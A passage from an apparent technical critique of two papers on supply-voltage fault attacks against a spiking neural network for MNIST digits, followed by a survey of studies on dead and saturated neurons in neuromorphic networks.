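| Threshold range (reset to threshold) | 8 mV | 5 mV |

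### How the network gives its answer

The network has no output layer. After training, Diehl and Cook switched off learning, froze the thresholds and presented the training images again. They labelled each excitatory neuron with the digit it had responded to most. To classify a new image, they averaged the firing rates of all neurons with the same label and chose the digit with the highest average. With 100 excitatory neurons, the network classified 82.9% of the test images correctly.

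Hazan and colleagues also assign labels to excitatory neurons, and their library offers more than one way to turn those neurons' spikes into an answer. Neither Penn State-led paper specifies which method it used. Both describe the learning as supervised, although the original network trains its connections without labels.

Without an attack, the group's network was 75.92% accurate, seven percentage points below Diehl and Cook's figure for a network of the same size.

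### What a loss of 85.65% means

The worst loss in both papers is 85.65% "below baseline accuracy". It cannot mean 85.65 percentage points, because the baseline is only 75.92% and the result would be negative. It has to be a share of the baseline:

$$75.92\% \times (1 - 0.8565) \approx 10.9\%$$

At 10.9% accuracy, the attacked network has in effect stopped recognising digits. Random guessing among the ten digits would score about 10%, and always answering with the same digit would score between 8.9% and 11.4% on the MNIST test images, depending on how common that digit is.

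A fall to exactly 10% would be a loss of 86.8%, so the worst attacks can differ only slightly. The three largest losses in the papers, 84.52%, 84.93% and 85.65%, leave accuracies between 10.9% and 11.8%. These accuracies differ by less than one point, which is too little to rank the attacks.

The papers do not state whether the smaller losses are also relative. The difference is small for a loss of 2%, but a loss of 28% would leave 54.7% accuracy if it is relative and 47.9% if it is absolute. The table below treats every loss as relative. It also matches the seven attacks in the journal paper to the five in the conference paper, which numbers some of them differently.

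| Journal attack | Conference attack | What the group changed | Worst loss given | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Input spikes | 1.9% (journal), 1.5% (conference) | 74.5%, 74.8% |
| 2 | none | Threshold range, both layers | 2.7% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 2 | Threshold value, excitatory layer | 7.32% | 70.4% |
| 4 | 3 | Threshold value, inhibitory layer | 84.52% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 4 | Threshold value, both layers | 85.65% | 10.9% |
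| 6 | none | Threshold value, for a quarter of training | 28% (excitatory), 30% (inhibitory), 32% (both) | 54.7%, 53.1%, 51.6% |
| 7 | 5 | Input spikes and thresholds together | 84.93% | 11.4% |

### Attack 1: weaker or stronger input spikes

To model the first attack, which disturbs only the current drivers, the group changed theta, which it describes as the rise in membrane voltage for each input spike. The worst accuracy loss was 1.5% in the conference paper, at a theta change of −20%, and 1.9% in the journal paper, at −30%. The −30% change is closer to the 32% drop in current in the driver simulations.

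A supply change that affects all drivers should cause a small loss of accuracy, because it scales the input to every excitatory neuron by the same proportion. When the input falls, all of the neurons charge more slowly, but the one whose learned shape best matches the image still tends to fire first.

The experiment may not have tested this. In BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*, theta is the adaptive part of the threshold, which rises each time the neuron fires. The journal paper's list of settings also gives theta as the threshold increment, with a value of 0.05. If the group reduced that increment by 30%, a neuron that had fired 100 times would have a threshold 3.5 mV above its starting value instead of 5 mV, ignoring the slow decay. The neuron would then fire slightly more readily, whereas a weaker driver makes it fire later. The group may have used its own variable with the same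 name, but based on the published description, Attack 1 is weak evidence that a driver fault is harmless.

### Attack 2: a wider or narrower threshold range

In the second attack, the group changed the distance between the reset voltage and the threshold by −50% to +50% in every neuron of both layers. The largest accuracy loss was 2.7%, at +30%.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to slower learning. A neuron with a wider range takes longer to fire, which increases the time between an input spike and the neuron's own spike, so STDP changes the connection by a smaller amount. If they are right, the network would need more training images to reach the same accuracy.

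The worst result came with a range 30% wider, although a range 50% wider should do more harm if that were the whole explanation. This suggests that differences of 2 or 3% in these simulations may be partly due to chance.

### Attacks 3 to 5: from part of a layer to the whole network

The next three attacks change the threshold value by up to 20% in either direction and leave the reset voltage unchanged. They include the experiments on local faults, in which the group varied the share of affected neurons in a layer from 0 to 100%.

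In the excitatory layer, accuracy stayed at or above the baseline for every threshold change with up to 90% of the neurons affected. Accuracy fell only when all 100 neurons were faulty, and the relative loss reached 7.32%, or 5.6 percentage points, at a threshold change of −20%.

The shape of this curve is odd. If each faulty neuron did about the same damage, the first 90 should cause about nine tenths of the loss. One might even expect mixed layers to do worse than uniform ones, because neurons with a lowered threshold would spike before the normal ones whether or not they matched the image better. The papers do not explain why the last ten neurons should matter so much, and a single unlucky training run would produce the same curve.

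The group tried four threshold changes on the inhibitory layer, and three of them reduced accuracy at every share of affected neurons. When the threshold was lowered by 20% in all 100 neurons, accuracy fell by 84.52%. The text of the papers gives no accuracy value for a partly faulty inhibitory layer, so it is unclear from the text how many of these neurons an attacker would have to reach to do serious damage.

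If two of the four threshold changes were increases and two were decreases, at least one of the three harmful changes must have been an increase. The inhibitory layer therefore seems to be sensitive to changes in both directions. When both layers were faulty, however, the group found that accuracy fell mainly when thresholds were lowered.

Attack 5 changed the thresholds of all 200 neurons, twice as many as the attack on the inhibitory layer alone. At −20%, the accuracy loss was 85.65%, less than one point more than in the inhibitory-layer attack, which had already removed almost all of the network's accuracy.

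Attacks 2 and 5 both affect all 200 neurons, but a 30% change reduced accuracy by 2.7% in Attack 2, while a 20% change reduced it by 85.65% in Attack 5. The group applied these percentages to different quantities. In Attack 2 they changed the gap between reset and threshold, which is 8 or 5 mV, and in Attack 5 they changed the threshold value itself, which is −52 or −40 mV. The 85.65% loss therefore depends on how the group converted a change in supply voltage into the simulator's millivolts.

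### Why the two layers respond so differently

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the layers. They argue that the inhibitory layer can make up for errors in the excitatory layer before it, but that nothing can make up for its own errors because it is the last layer before the output.

That explanation does not fit how the network works. Diehl and Cook, and later Hazan and colleagues, read the answer from the excitatory neurons. The inhibitory neurons send their spikes only back to the excitatory layer and have no learning connections, so the "loss in learning" the group describes cannot occur in the inhibitory layer itself. The explanation would make more sense if the group had read its answers from the inhibitory neurons, which normally repeat their partners' spikes, but neither paper mentions such a change.

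The wiring is a better explanation. A faulty excitatory neuron directly affects its own response and that of its inhibitory partner, while a faulty inhibitory neuron affects 99 of the 100 excitatory neurons. If ten of the 100 inhibitory neurons fired all the time, every excitatory neuron would receive constant suppression from nine or ten of them, including the 90 excitatory neurons whose own partners worked normally.

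Silent inhibitory neurons should do less harm. If ten fell silent, ten excitatory neurons could no longer suppress competing neurons, but the other 90 still could. BindsNET's excitatory layer also allows at most one spike per time step by default, so some competition would remain even if the whole inhibitory layer stopped working.

An inhibitory neuron normally fires once for each spike from its excitatory partner. A moderate change in its threshold should make no difference as long as one spike still triggers it and it does not fire otherwise. If accuracy falls to the level of guessing, one of these conditions has probably failed. At a threshold change of −20%, it seems more likely that the inhibitory neurons are firing without being triggered. This could stop the excitatory layer from firing, and it would then neither learn nor classify inputs. Spike counts from the two layers would show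 whether this happens, but the papers do not report them.

The excitatory layer can withstand some faults on its own. Lowering the threshold of every neuron makes them all fire faster but largely preserves their firing order. When only some neurons are faulty, the adaptive threshold counteracts the imbalance by making neurons that fire too often harder to trigger. The network can also tolerate a few neurons that respond badly, because an average of ten neurons represent each digit.

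The adaptive threshold rises by only 0.05 mV per spike, so a neuron whose threshold has dropped by 2.5 mV has to fire 50 extra times to make up the difference. Diehl and Cook repeated each image with stronger input until the excitatory layer had produced at least five spikes. At that minimum, the average neuron in a layer of 100 would fire 50 times over 1,000 images and 3,000 times over 60,000. The excitatory layer's resistance to faults may therefore depend on the length of training, for which the two papers give conflicting figures.

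### Attack 6: faults during part of the training

In the sixth attack, the group applied the worst threshold change from Attacks 3 to 5 for between 0 and 100% of the training period. A fault lasting a quarter of the training period reduced accuracy by 28% when it affected the excitatory layer, 30% for the inhibitory layer and 32% for both. Accuracy fell most when the fault lasted for all of training.

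These figures conflict with Attack 3, in which the same fault in the excitatory layer reduced accuracy by 7.32% when it lasted throughout training. The paper reports the excitatory layer's largest loss at 100% of training, which is inconsistent with an otherwise plausible explanation, that neurons can adapt to a constant fault as they train but are disrupted when a short fault suddenly shifts their thresholds. Unless the two experiments used different settings, at least one of these results must be wrong.

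For the inhibitory layer and for both layers together, the results are at least consistent with the earlier attacks. They may mean that a temporary fault does lasting damage, but this depends on when the group measured accuracy. If the score were an average over the whole training period, a network that guessed for a quarter of the time and worked normally for the rest would average about 60%. That would account for a loss of 21%, leaving 9 to 11 points of the reported loss to explain. If the group measured accuracy after training, once the supply had recovered, all of the loss would be lasting damage.

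The paper also doesn't report when the faulty quarter occurred, which would matter to an attacker who can choose the timing. A fault at the start would leave the network three quarters of the images in which to recover, while a fault at the end would leave none.

### Attack 7: the whole chip on one supply

To simulate the black-box attack on a shared supply, the group changed theta and the thresholds together. The worst loss was 84.93%.

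Attack 7 is the most practical result for an attacker because it needs no laser and no map of the chip. It reduces accuracy to 11.4%, half a point above Attack 5, so the added change in the input spikes made no visible difference. The circuit results suggested that the driver would have a much larger effect, at least in the Axon Hillock neuron. If theta was the threshold increment, Attack 7 did not include the driver's effect at all, which would explain why the two results are so close.

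The journal paper states that Attack 7 changed the thresholds using the method of Attack 2, which alters the threshold range. This is probably a mistake, because that method alone never reduced accuracy by more than 2.7%, and the conference paper reports the same 84.93% figure but describes only changes to the threshold value.

### Conflicting settings and missing repeats

The conference paper gives the baseline of 75.92% for 1,000 training images. The journal paper gives the same 75.92% for 60,000, although it also states that all experiments used 1,000. The learning rates differ as well:

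| Setting | Conference paper | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training images for the baseline | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Learning rate after a sending neuron's spike | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate after a receiving neuron's spike | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Baseline accuracy | 75.92% | 75.92% |

The second of these learning rates is 50 times higher in the journal paper. Two networks trained with such different settings would be very unlikely to reach the same accuracy to two decimal places. The papers also report identical losses, to two decimals, for the four threshold-value attacks they share. Most likely the journal paper reuses the earlier results, and at least one of the two lists of settings does not describe the runs that produced them.

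The baseline accuracy of 75.92% can't be a single score on 1,000 images, because such a score would be a multiple of 0.1%. The group must have scored more images or averaged several scores. The scores may come from training images, since neither paper mentions the 10,000 MNIST test images and the journal paper plots accuracy as training progresses.

Neither paper reports repeated runs or error bars. Diehl and Cook presented the full test set to their network ten times and found a standard deviation of about 0.1%. That figure covers only the randomness of the input spikes, because they used the same trained network each time. The group's experiments change the conditions during training, and networks that start from different random connections can also turn out differently. Measuring that variation would require repeating the training.

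Scoring on a limited number of images also adds some noise. For an accuracy near 76%, the standard error is about 1.4 points on 1,000 images and 0.4 points on 10,000. The losses in Attacks 1 and 2 are between 1.1 and 2.0 points. With 1,000 images, they would be indistinguishable from chance, and even with 10,000, ordinary variation between training runs could account for them. The 7.32% loss in the excitatory layer is probably too large to be scoring noise, but it could still be partly due to an unlucky training run. A fall from 76% to 11% is far too large to be due to chance.

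The papers describe corrupting "training parameters", but they do not state whether the thresholds returned to normal before the group measured how accurately the network classified images. If the faults were still present, the network might recover some or all of its accuracy once the supply returned to normal. If the group had removed the faults, the damage would be in the learned connections and would remain until the network was retrained.

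The answer also determines which attackers the results apply to. The journal paper's introduction says the timed attack covers "training/inference" (inference is the use of a trained network), but the experiment varies only the share of training. None of the seven attacks disturbs the supply of a normally trained network during use. The papers therefore give no accuracy figure for an attack by an outsider who gets hold of a finished device with fixed connections.

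## Whether the worst accuracy loss follows from the circuit results

The 85.65% loss comes from a simulation in which Nagarajan and colleagues lowered every neuron's threshold by 20%. They chose 20% because a 20% drop in supply voltage had lowered the thresholds of their analog circuits by about 18%. The two threshold percentages measure different things. The 18% is a share of the distance the circuit's membrane voltage must climb before the neuron fires. In the simulation, the threshold is a negative number on a scale borrowed from biology, and 20% of it is more than the simulated neuron's whole climb.

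The worst accuracy loss therefore does not seem to follow from the circuit results, although a more faithful simulation might still find a serious loss. This inference rests on the published settings and the simulator's rules, and only rerunning the experiments could confirm it.

### Two ways to move a threshold

In both circuits, the membrane voltage returns to about 0 V after a spike, and the threshold is 0.5 V. The voltage must therefore rise by the full threshold to spike again, so an 18% lower threshold makes that rise 18% smaller.

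The membrane potential of the simulated neurons rises 8 mV (excitatory) or 5 mV (inhibitory) from reset to threshold. Nagarajan and colleagues simulate supply faults in two ways. The range method changes the size of this rise by up to 50%, and the value method changes the threshold itself (−52 mV for excitatory neurons, −40 mV for inhibitory) by up to 20%.

The 100-neuron network never lost more than 2.7% of its accuracy to range changes. All the larger losses in the seven attacks appear to come from changes to the threshold value. A 20% change is 10.4 mV for a 52 mV threshold and 8 mV for a 40 mV threshold, or 130% and 160% of the climbs affected. In the Axon Hillock circuit, a 130% change would lower the 0.5 V threshold by 0.65 V, to −0.15 V. That threshold moves by 0.43 V per volt of supply, so by linear extrapolation the attacker would need a supply of about −0.5 V.

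A general conversion from circuit to simulator is

$$V'_{th} = V_0 + (1+\delta)\,(V_{th} - V_0)$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional change in the circuit's threshold and $V_0$ is the simulated voltage that corresponds to 0 V in the circuit. Setting $V_0$ to the reset voltage gives the range method. Another option is to set it to the resting voltage, the level to which the leak pulls the membrane. The circuits rest and reset at about the same level, but the simulated neurons do not, so either choice is defensible. The value method in effect sets $V_0$ to 0 mV, which lies far above the threshold and corresponds to no starting point for the neuron.

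The table shows where each method puts the thresholds, in millivolts. The last two rows are different readings of "−20%" in the value method.

| | Excitatory neuron | Inhibitory neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage | −65 | −60 |
| Reset voltage | −60 | −45 |
| Normal threshold | −52 | −40 |
| Climb from reset 20% shorter | −53.6 | −41 |
| Climb from rest 20% shorter | −54.6 | −44 |
| Threshold value lowered by 20% | −62.4 | −48 |
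| Threshold value multiplied by 0.8 | −41.6 | −32 |

BindsNET's update rule shows that the zero on the simulated scale is arbitrary. At each time step, the software moves the membrane voltage a fixed fraction of the way towards rest, adds the input and checks whether the result has reached the threshold. Adding 65 mV to all of an excitatory neuron's voltages, including its threshold, would not change when it fires. However, its threshold would then be 13 mV, and a 20% change would move it by 2.6 mV instead of 10.4 mV, even though the effect of a real supply attack cannot depend on where a programmer puts zero.

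Measured from reset, an 18% shift in the circuit corresponds to 1.4 mV for an excitatory neuron and 0.9 mV for an inhibitory one. Measured from rest, it corresponds to 2.3 mV and 3.6 mV. These shifts are between about 2% and 9% of the threshold values. The closest published result is for an Axon Hillock neuron modified with a larger transistor. The neuron's threshold fell by only 5.23% at 0.8 V. Nagarajan and colleagues give the resulting accuracy loss as 3.49% and compare it directly with the 85.65% loss, which suggests that they used the value method for both.

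### If "−20%" lowered the thresholds

The papers describe the worst case as a threshold "reduced by 20%", which matches the effect of a low supply voltage on the circuits. On this reading, the thresholds fall to −62.4 and −48 mV, below the reset voltages of −60 and −45 mV. This violates the journal paper's neuron model, which requires the threshold to be above both the resting and reset voltages.

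A lowered threshold meets the reset voltage when the shift equals the climb:

$$\frac{8}{52} = 15.4\% \;\text{(excitatory)}, \qquad \frac{5}{40} = 12.5\% \;\text{(inhibitory)}$$

With a larger shift, a neuron that has just fired resets to a voltage already above its threshold. In BindsNET, a neuron spikes whenever its voltage is at or above the threshold, and the refractory period blocks only its inputs. The neuron can therefore keep firing without any input.

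The leak raises these limits slightly, because the voltage falls a little before the software checks it again. With a time step of 1 ms and the inhibitory neuron's leak time constant of 10 ms, the voltage one step after a reset is

$$-60 + 15\,e^{-0.1} = -46.4\ \text{mV}$$

An inhibitory neuron therefore keeps firing only if its threshold is at or below −46.4 mV, a shift of at least 16.1%. The excitatory neuron leaks more slowly and keeps firing if the shift is at least 15.5%. A 20% shift exceeds both minimums, as would an 18% shift applied to the same values.

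The damage depends on how strongly the layers are connected. mlcodepatterns, a website that catalogues code changes, reproduces the April 2019 version of BindsNET's code for building this network. The voltages, learning rates and adaptive-threshold settings in that code match the journal paper's list, so the group probably kept BindsNET's default connection strengths too. With those defaults, one inhibitory spike lowers the voltage of each of 99 excitatory neurons by 17.5 mV.

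An inhibitory neuron with a threshold of −48 mV rests at −60 mV, so it stays silent until its excitatory partner first fires. After that it fires every millisecond. The input from the image is too weak to overcome this much inhibition. The default code fixes the total strength of each excitatory neuron's input connections at 78.4 mV, so at Diehl and Cook's maximum rate of 63.75 spikes per second, even a perfectly matched image would supply only about 5 mV per millisecond. One stuck inhibitory neuron would silence every excitatory neuron except its partner, and a second would silence that partner too.

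Excitatory neurons can recover from the same state. Their adaptive thresholds rise by 0.05 mV with each spike, so after about 47 spikes the threshold is high enough to stop the repeated firing. Inhibitory neurons have no adaptive threshold in BindsNET and would stay stuck. This difference, together with the wiring of the two layers, could explain why the same 20% change reduced accuracy so much more in the inhibitory layer.

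Even so, stuck inhibitory neurons might not reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. If the software returned all voltages to rest before each image, the excitatory layer would produce a few spikes before the inhibitory neurons silenced it, and the network might still learn from them. If the voltages carried over from one image to the next, the excitatory layer could stop spiking for the rest of the run. The network would then give the same answer to every image and score about 10%. The papers do not specify whether the software reset the voltages between images.

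### If "−20%" raised the thresholds

Multiplying −52 by 0.8 gives −41.6, which is a higher threshold. A program that multiplied every threshold by 0.8 would therefore simulate the opposite of what a low supply does to the circuits. Nothing in the papers' wording suggests that this happened, but the mistake is easy to make with negative numbers.

With the default connection strength, one excitatory spike raises its inhibitory partner's voltage by 22.5 mV, from −60 to −37.5 mV. This is 2.5 mV above the normal threshold of −40 mV, but below a threshold of −32 mV. With the higher threshold, the inhibitory neuron would fire only if a second spike arrived within about 14 ms of the first, before too much of the first spike's effect had leaked away. A single spike is no longer enough once the threshold is raised by more than 6.25%.

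Suppression would then arrive late or not at all. If the fault affected both layers, the excitatory neurons would also fire less often, because their voltage would have to rise 18.4 mV from reset instead of 8 mV, and two spikes within 14 ms would become rarer. The accuracy loss is hard to predict because BindsNET's limit of one excitatory spike per time step would preserve some competition.

### How well this fits the published results

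According to these calculations, an inhibitory neuron works normally if its threshold is above −46.4 mV and no higher than −37.5 mV. If the group applied its range changes by moving the threshold, a 50% change in either direction would put it between −42.5 and −37.5 mV. The mildest threshold attack would then be the one that kept the inhibitory neurons within their normal range.

The inhibitory-layer attack gives a more specific check. The text of the papers reports that three of the four threshold changes reduced accuracy, but it does not list the four. Suppose they were −20%, −10%, +10% and +20%:

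| Stated change | If a minus sign means a lower threshold | If the program multiplied the negative value |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | −48 mV, keeps firing | −32 mV, misses single spikes |
| −10% | −44 mV, works normally | −36 mV, misses single spikes |
| +10% | −36 mV, misses single spikes | −44 mV, works normally |
| +20% | −32 mV, misses single spikes | −48 mV, keeps firing |

Both readings predict exactly three harmful changes but differ on which change is harmless, so the result at −10% would show which is right. The agreement is encouraging, but one count out of four is weak evidence, and the four values are a guess.

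The results of the attack on both layers favour the first reading. Nagarajan and colleagues found that accuracy fell mainly when they decreased the thresholds, and neurons that never stop firing should reduce accuracy more than neurons that sometimes miss a spike. On the second reading, neurons would fire without stopping at +20%, where the group does not report a collapse in accuracy.

The result for the modified neuron fits either reading. A 5.23% change puts the inhibitory threshold at −42.1 or −37.9 mV, and the second value is just inside the normal range. If accuracy fell in proportion to the threshold change, a 3.49% loss at a 5.23% change would imply a loss of about 13% at a 20% change. The much larger published loss suggests that the network stops working properly between these two changes, as the calculation predicts. Published results at finer steps could show whether that happens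 near 6% or 16%.

### What a shared supply would do

The attack on the whole chip's supply has the same problem. Its 84.93% loss almost certainly comes from the value method too, although the journal paper labels it differently.

A faithful version of the attack would change the thresholds and the input pulses together, which reveals a weakness that may be absent from the published attacks. At 0.8 V the driver's pulses are 32% weaker, so one excitatory spike would raise its inhibitory partner's voltage by 15.3 mV instead of 22.5 mV, to −44.7 mV. That is too low to trigger the inhibitory neuron, whose threshold would be −40.9 mV if its shift is measured from reset, or −43.6 mV if measured from rest. At 1.2 V the stronger pulse would easily trigger the neuron.

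A low supply could therefore weaken the network's inhibition even though it also lowers the thresholds. An attack on the drivers alone could do the same, since the threshold would stay at −40 mV and the pulse would fall even further short of it. If the "theta" in the group's driver attack was the threshold increment, as BindsNET's documentation indicates, none of the seven attacks tested this fault.

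The weakness depends on the software's narrow default margin. With a connection strength of 30 mV instead of 22.5 mV, a single spike would still trigger the inhibitory neuron even if pulses were 32% weaker and the threshold were unchanged. A chip designer who knew about the problem could probably allow for it.

### Where the group's concern may still hold

The circuit simulations are good evidence that supply voltage moves real thresholds, and some circuits may have a smaller gap between reset voltage and threshold than the two in the papers. For example, a neuron might reset to 0.42 V from a stable source but take its 0.5 V threshold from the supply. An 18% drop would lower the threshold to 0.41 V, below the reset voltage, and the neuron would behave much like the simulated ones that never stop firing. If the reset voltage came from the same supply, both would fall together and the threshold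 would stay higher.

Memristor neurons might have a similar problem if a change in supply voltage disturbs the pulse that resets them. A neuron that is still close to its firing threshold after a reset needs little input to fire again.

Changes to the threshold range may also sometimes be harmful. Nagarajan and colleagues report that average accuracy fell by 17.18% under range changes in a test with 400 neurons per layer, which they attribute to the larger number of faulty neurons. However, they give no score for a fault-free network of that size, and a larger network may just need more training.

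### A rerun that would settle the matter

No independent replication or published critique of these results appears to exist. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) cites the conference paper, but the citation alone does not show that the results were tested. The journal paper's data statement refers readers to the article, its supplement and the corresponding author, but does not mention code.

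The experiment should be fairly easy to repeat. *bindsnet Documentation* (Saunders and Hazan, 2026) describes an example script that nearly reproduces the Diehl and Cook network. The library accepts a separate threshold for each neuron, so a researcher can simulate faults in part of a layer, and it can record every spike and membrane voltage.

A rerun could first reproduce the 75.92% baseline with each paper's learning rates, then apply both interpretations of "−20%" to see which gives the published losses. Testing thresholds in steps of 1% would show where accuracy collapses. The calculated limits for inhibitory neurons are a 16.1% decrease and a 6.25% increase.

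Halving the time step to 0.5 ms would be a particularly useful test of whether the simulator's settings cause the collapse. The membrane would leak less between threshold checks, so the limit for a lowered inhibitory threshold should move from 16.1% to 14.3%. If the collapse moved with it, the settings would be responsible, since an analog circuit has no time step. Adding a constant to all the voltages and repeating the 20% change would be another way to test this.

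The next step would be to simulate the supply faults expected from the circuit results. Researchers would change the length of the climb by −18% or +17% and the strength of every incoming pulse by 32% in either direction, first separately and then together. They would need to measure the climb from both reset and rest, because the papers give no reason to prefer one. Each condition should include several training runs from different random connections and a final score on the 10,000 test images, with the fault present during training, testing or both.

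A second simulator would help separate the network's behaviour from BindsNET's rules. A Brian 2 version of the same network prevents an excitatory neuron from spiking for 50 ms after each spike, so a stuck neuron could fire at most 20 times a second instead of 1,000.

If accuracy collapsed only when a threshold fell below the reset voltage, we could infer little about these two circuits from the 85.65% loss. But if it also collapsed when the driver's pulses weakened by 32%, a low supply voltage would be a serious threat to this network, though for a different reason from the one the papers give.

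## What experiments with dead and saturated neurons add

The largest losses in the Penn State-led simulations may have come from inhibitory neurons that never stopped firing. Researchers who study the reliability of neuromorphic chips have tested this kind of fault directly by forcing a neuron to fire constantly (saturated) or never (dead) and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. In three networks with between 404 and 25,099 neurons, a single saturated neuron was enough to reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing.

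### Forcing one neuron at a time

The experiment begins with a trained network whose connections no longer change. Software replaces one neuron's output with a spike at every time step, or with no spikes. The researchers run the test set, record the accuracy, restore the neuron and repeat the process with the next one.

These experiments set a neuron's output directly, which avoids the problem of converting a supply voltage into simulated millivolts. They also introduce the fault only after training, so the results apply to an outsider with a finished device, a case for which the Penn State-led papers give no accuracy figures. But they assume that the neuron is dead or saturated without simulating the cause.

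An extreme supply disturbance could plausibly make a neuron go dead. A neuron goes dead when its supply is too low for its amplifier to complete a spike, or when its input is too weak to overcome the leak. In *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2021), Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues described another way this can happen. Their analog neuron uses a comparator to detect the threshold, and cutting off the comparator's bias current, the small current that keeps it working, holds the neuron's output at zero. They proposed this as a way to switch off a faulty neuron, but a disturbance that removed the bias current would have the same effect.

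Göğebakan, Magliano and colleagues (2024) explain in *SpikingJET* that saturation can occur when a fault holds the membrane voltage above the threshold. This would happen if the threshold were below the reset voltage, or if the reset path were too weak to remove the incoming current. Raptis, Kling and colleagues simulated a third cause in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*. They kept one transistor in an analog neuron's positive feedback path switched on, so the capacitor continued charging without any input and the neuron fired continuously. They used a built-in switch to do this, so it remains unclear whether a supply disturbance could hold the transistor on.

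Neither of the neuron circuits in the Penn State-led work became dead or saturated between 0.8 and 1.2 V. The single-neuron experiments therefore do not test the effects found in those simulations, such as an 18% lower threshold or a 54% delay. They also do not test slight disturbances to many neurons or glitches that last for only part of an input, because they keep one neuron dead or saturated throughout every test sample.

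### Which neurons matter most

The 2021 study used two networks. One classified N-MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits recorded with an event camera, whose pixels send spikes when brightness changes. The other classified DVS128 Gesture, a set of event-camera recordings of 29 people making 11 hand and arm gestures. Without faults, the first network was 98.08% accurate and the second was 82.2% accurate.

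Unlike the Penn State-led network, these two pass spikes through a series of layers to an output layer with one neuron per class. The network picks the class whose neuron fires most. Training used a form of backpropagation, which adjusts the connections to reduce errors on labelled examples.

Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues tested dead neurons, saturated neurons and neurons with altered timing. Dead neurons reduced accuracy only in the last hidden layer and the output layer, while saturated neurons could reduce it in any layer of the gesture network. They altered the timing by changing how long each input spike continued to affect a neuron. In the digit network's output layer, accuracy dropped only when this duration fell by more than half or doubled, and never by more than 10%. The gesture network's output layer was much more sensitive to these changes.

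Raptis and colleagues ran a larger campaign in 2025 with the same two tasks and a third, Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD), a set of spoken German and English digits converted into spikes. They forced every neuron in each network, one at a time, to be dead and then saturated. They called a fault critical if it made the network misclassify at least one sample that it had previously classified correctly.

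| | N-MNIST | DVS128 Gesture | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,790 | 25,099 | 404 |
| Accuracy without faults | 98.19% | 86.36% | 76.59% |
| Neurons critical when saturated | 1,598 (89%) | 22,877 (91%) | 404 (100%) |
| Neurons critical when dead | 1,324 (74%) | 2,501 (10%) | 390 (97%) |
| Largest loss in layer 1 | 3.99 | 69.32 | 71.42 |
| Largest loss in layer 2 | 0.61 | 2.65 | 66.43 |
| Largest loss in layer 3 | 1.97 | 77.27 | 70.23 |
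| Largest loss in layer 4 | 89.29 | 77.27 | 72.08 |
| Largest loss in layer 5 | 89.29 | – | – |

A saturated neuron caused the largest loss of accuracy in every layer. These losses must be in percentage points, because a loss of 77.27 points leaves the gesture network at 9.09%, or one in eleven. The network would get the same score by always choosing the same gesture, if all gestures are equally common. The worst faults leave the N-MNIST and SHD networks at 8.9% and 4.5%, close to the equivalent scores of one in ten and one in twenty.

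The high shares of critical neurons are less alarming than they look. One new error among the 10,000 N-MNIST test samples lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points. The N-MNIST network has 84 neurons in its fourth layer and ten in its output layer. The other 1,696 neurons, 95% of the total, are in layers where no single fault lowered accuracy by more than 3.99 points. The shares are also hard to compare between networks, because a mild fault has far more chances to cause an error on 10,000 samples than on the 261 in the gesture test set.

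Far fewer neurons count as critical under a stricter definition. Using the fault simulation tool *SpikeFI*, Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024) classed a neuron as critical if a fault in it visibly reduced accuracy. Their N-MNIST network was insensitive to faults in its first two layers, and only 2% of the neurons in its third layer were critical.

The effects are simplest in the output layer. A saturated output neuron always wins, so the network assigns every input to that neuron's class, whereas a dead one only stops the network from recognising the class it represents. With ten classes, a saturated neuron reduces accuracy to about 10%, while a dead one lowers it by about 10 percentage points.

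A saturated neuron in an early layer can have a similar effect, because its constant spikes spread through the network. When Raptis and colleagues saturated one of the 16,384 neurons in the gesture network's first layer, the output neuron for the correct gesture stopped firing on one recording. Another output neuron produced more than 100 extra spikes, and the network misclassified a circling left arm as a wave of the right hand.

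The same fault in the second layer caused a loss of at most 2.65 points. The 2021 study had already found that saturated neurons did more damage in the first layer of its gesture network than in the second, and linked this to the first layer's smaller number of outgoing connections. Those connections lead to neurons with few inputs. In the layout of the 2021 network, a second-layer neuron combines 144 inputs and a third-layer neuron combines 2,048, so one stuck input is a much larger share of what a second-layer neuron receives.

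A fault's effect therefore depends on the strength of each connection as well as the number of neurons the fault reaches, as in the calculations for the inhibitory neurons in the Penn State-led network.

### When more than one neuron fails

Researchers have also varied the number of faulty neurons, mostly with dead ones. The 2021 study silenced a growing share of the last hidden layer, the most critical hidden layer. The N-MNIST network, trained with dropout (which randomly switches neurons off during training), lost no accuracy with up to 40% of that layer dead. The gesture network stayed above 80% accuracy with 102 of 512 neurons dead, compared with 87.88% without faults.

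In *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm*, Theilman and Aimone (2026) found similar tolerance in a spiking network that solves differential equations. They could remove up to 32% of the neurons before accuracy degraded significantly. None of these figures apply to saturated neurons, which add false spikes instead of removing real ones.

Gleyo and Girau (2026), in *Population coding to improve fault tolerance of neuromorphic networks in regression tasks*, compared both faults at the same rates. Their networks predict a number, such as a car's fuel economy, instead of choosing a class. The researchers chose 2%, 6% or 10% of the neurons at random and averaged the errors over 25 trained networks with 50 random selections each. Without faults, the fuel-economy network with a single output neuron had a typical error of 2.54 miles per gallon. The error rose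 as follows:

| Share of neurons affected | Error when dead | Error when saturated |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.96 | 4.40 |
| 6% | 4.23 | 6.89 |
| 10% | 5.30 | 8.86 |

Saturating 2% of this network's neurons did more harm than killing 6% of them. Saturation was also worse at every fault rate on the other four datasets in the comparison. However, the averages combine harmless selections of neurons with disastrous ones, so they do not show how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the neurons.

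A network can sometimes adapt to faults that are present during training. In *SpikeFI*, the N-MNIST network was trained with randomly chosen neuron and synapse faults outside the output layer. With up to 100 faults, it learned more slowly but still reached its normal accuracy. With more than 100, its accuracy began to fall. An attacker who saturates a neuron in a finished device does so after training, so the network cannot adapt in this way.

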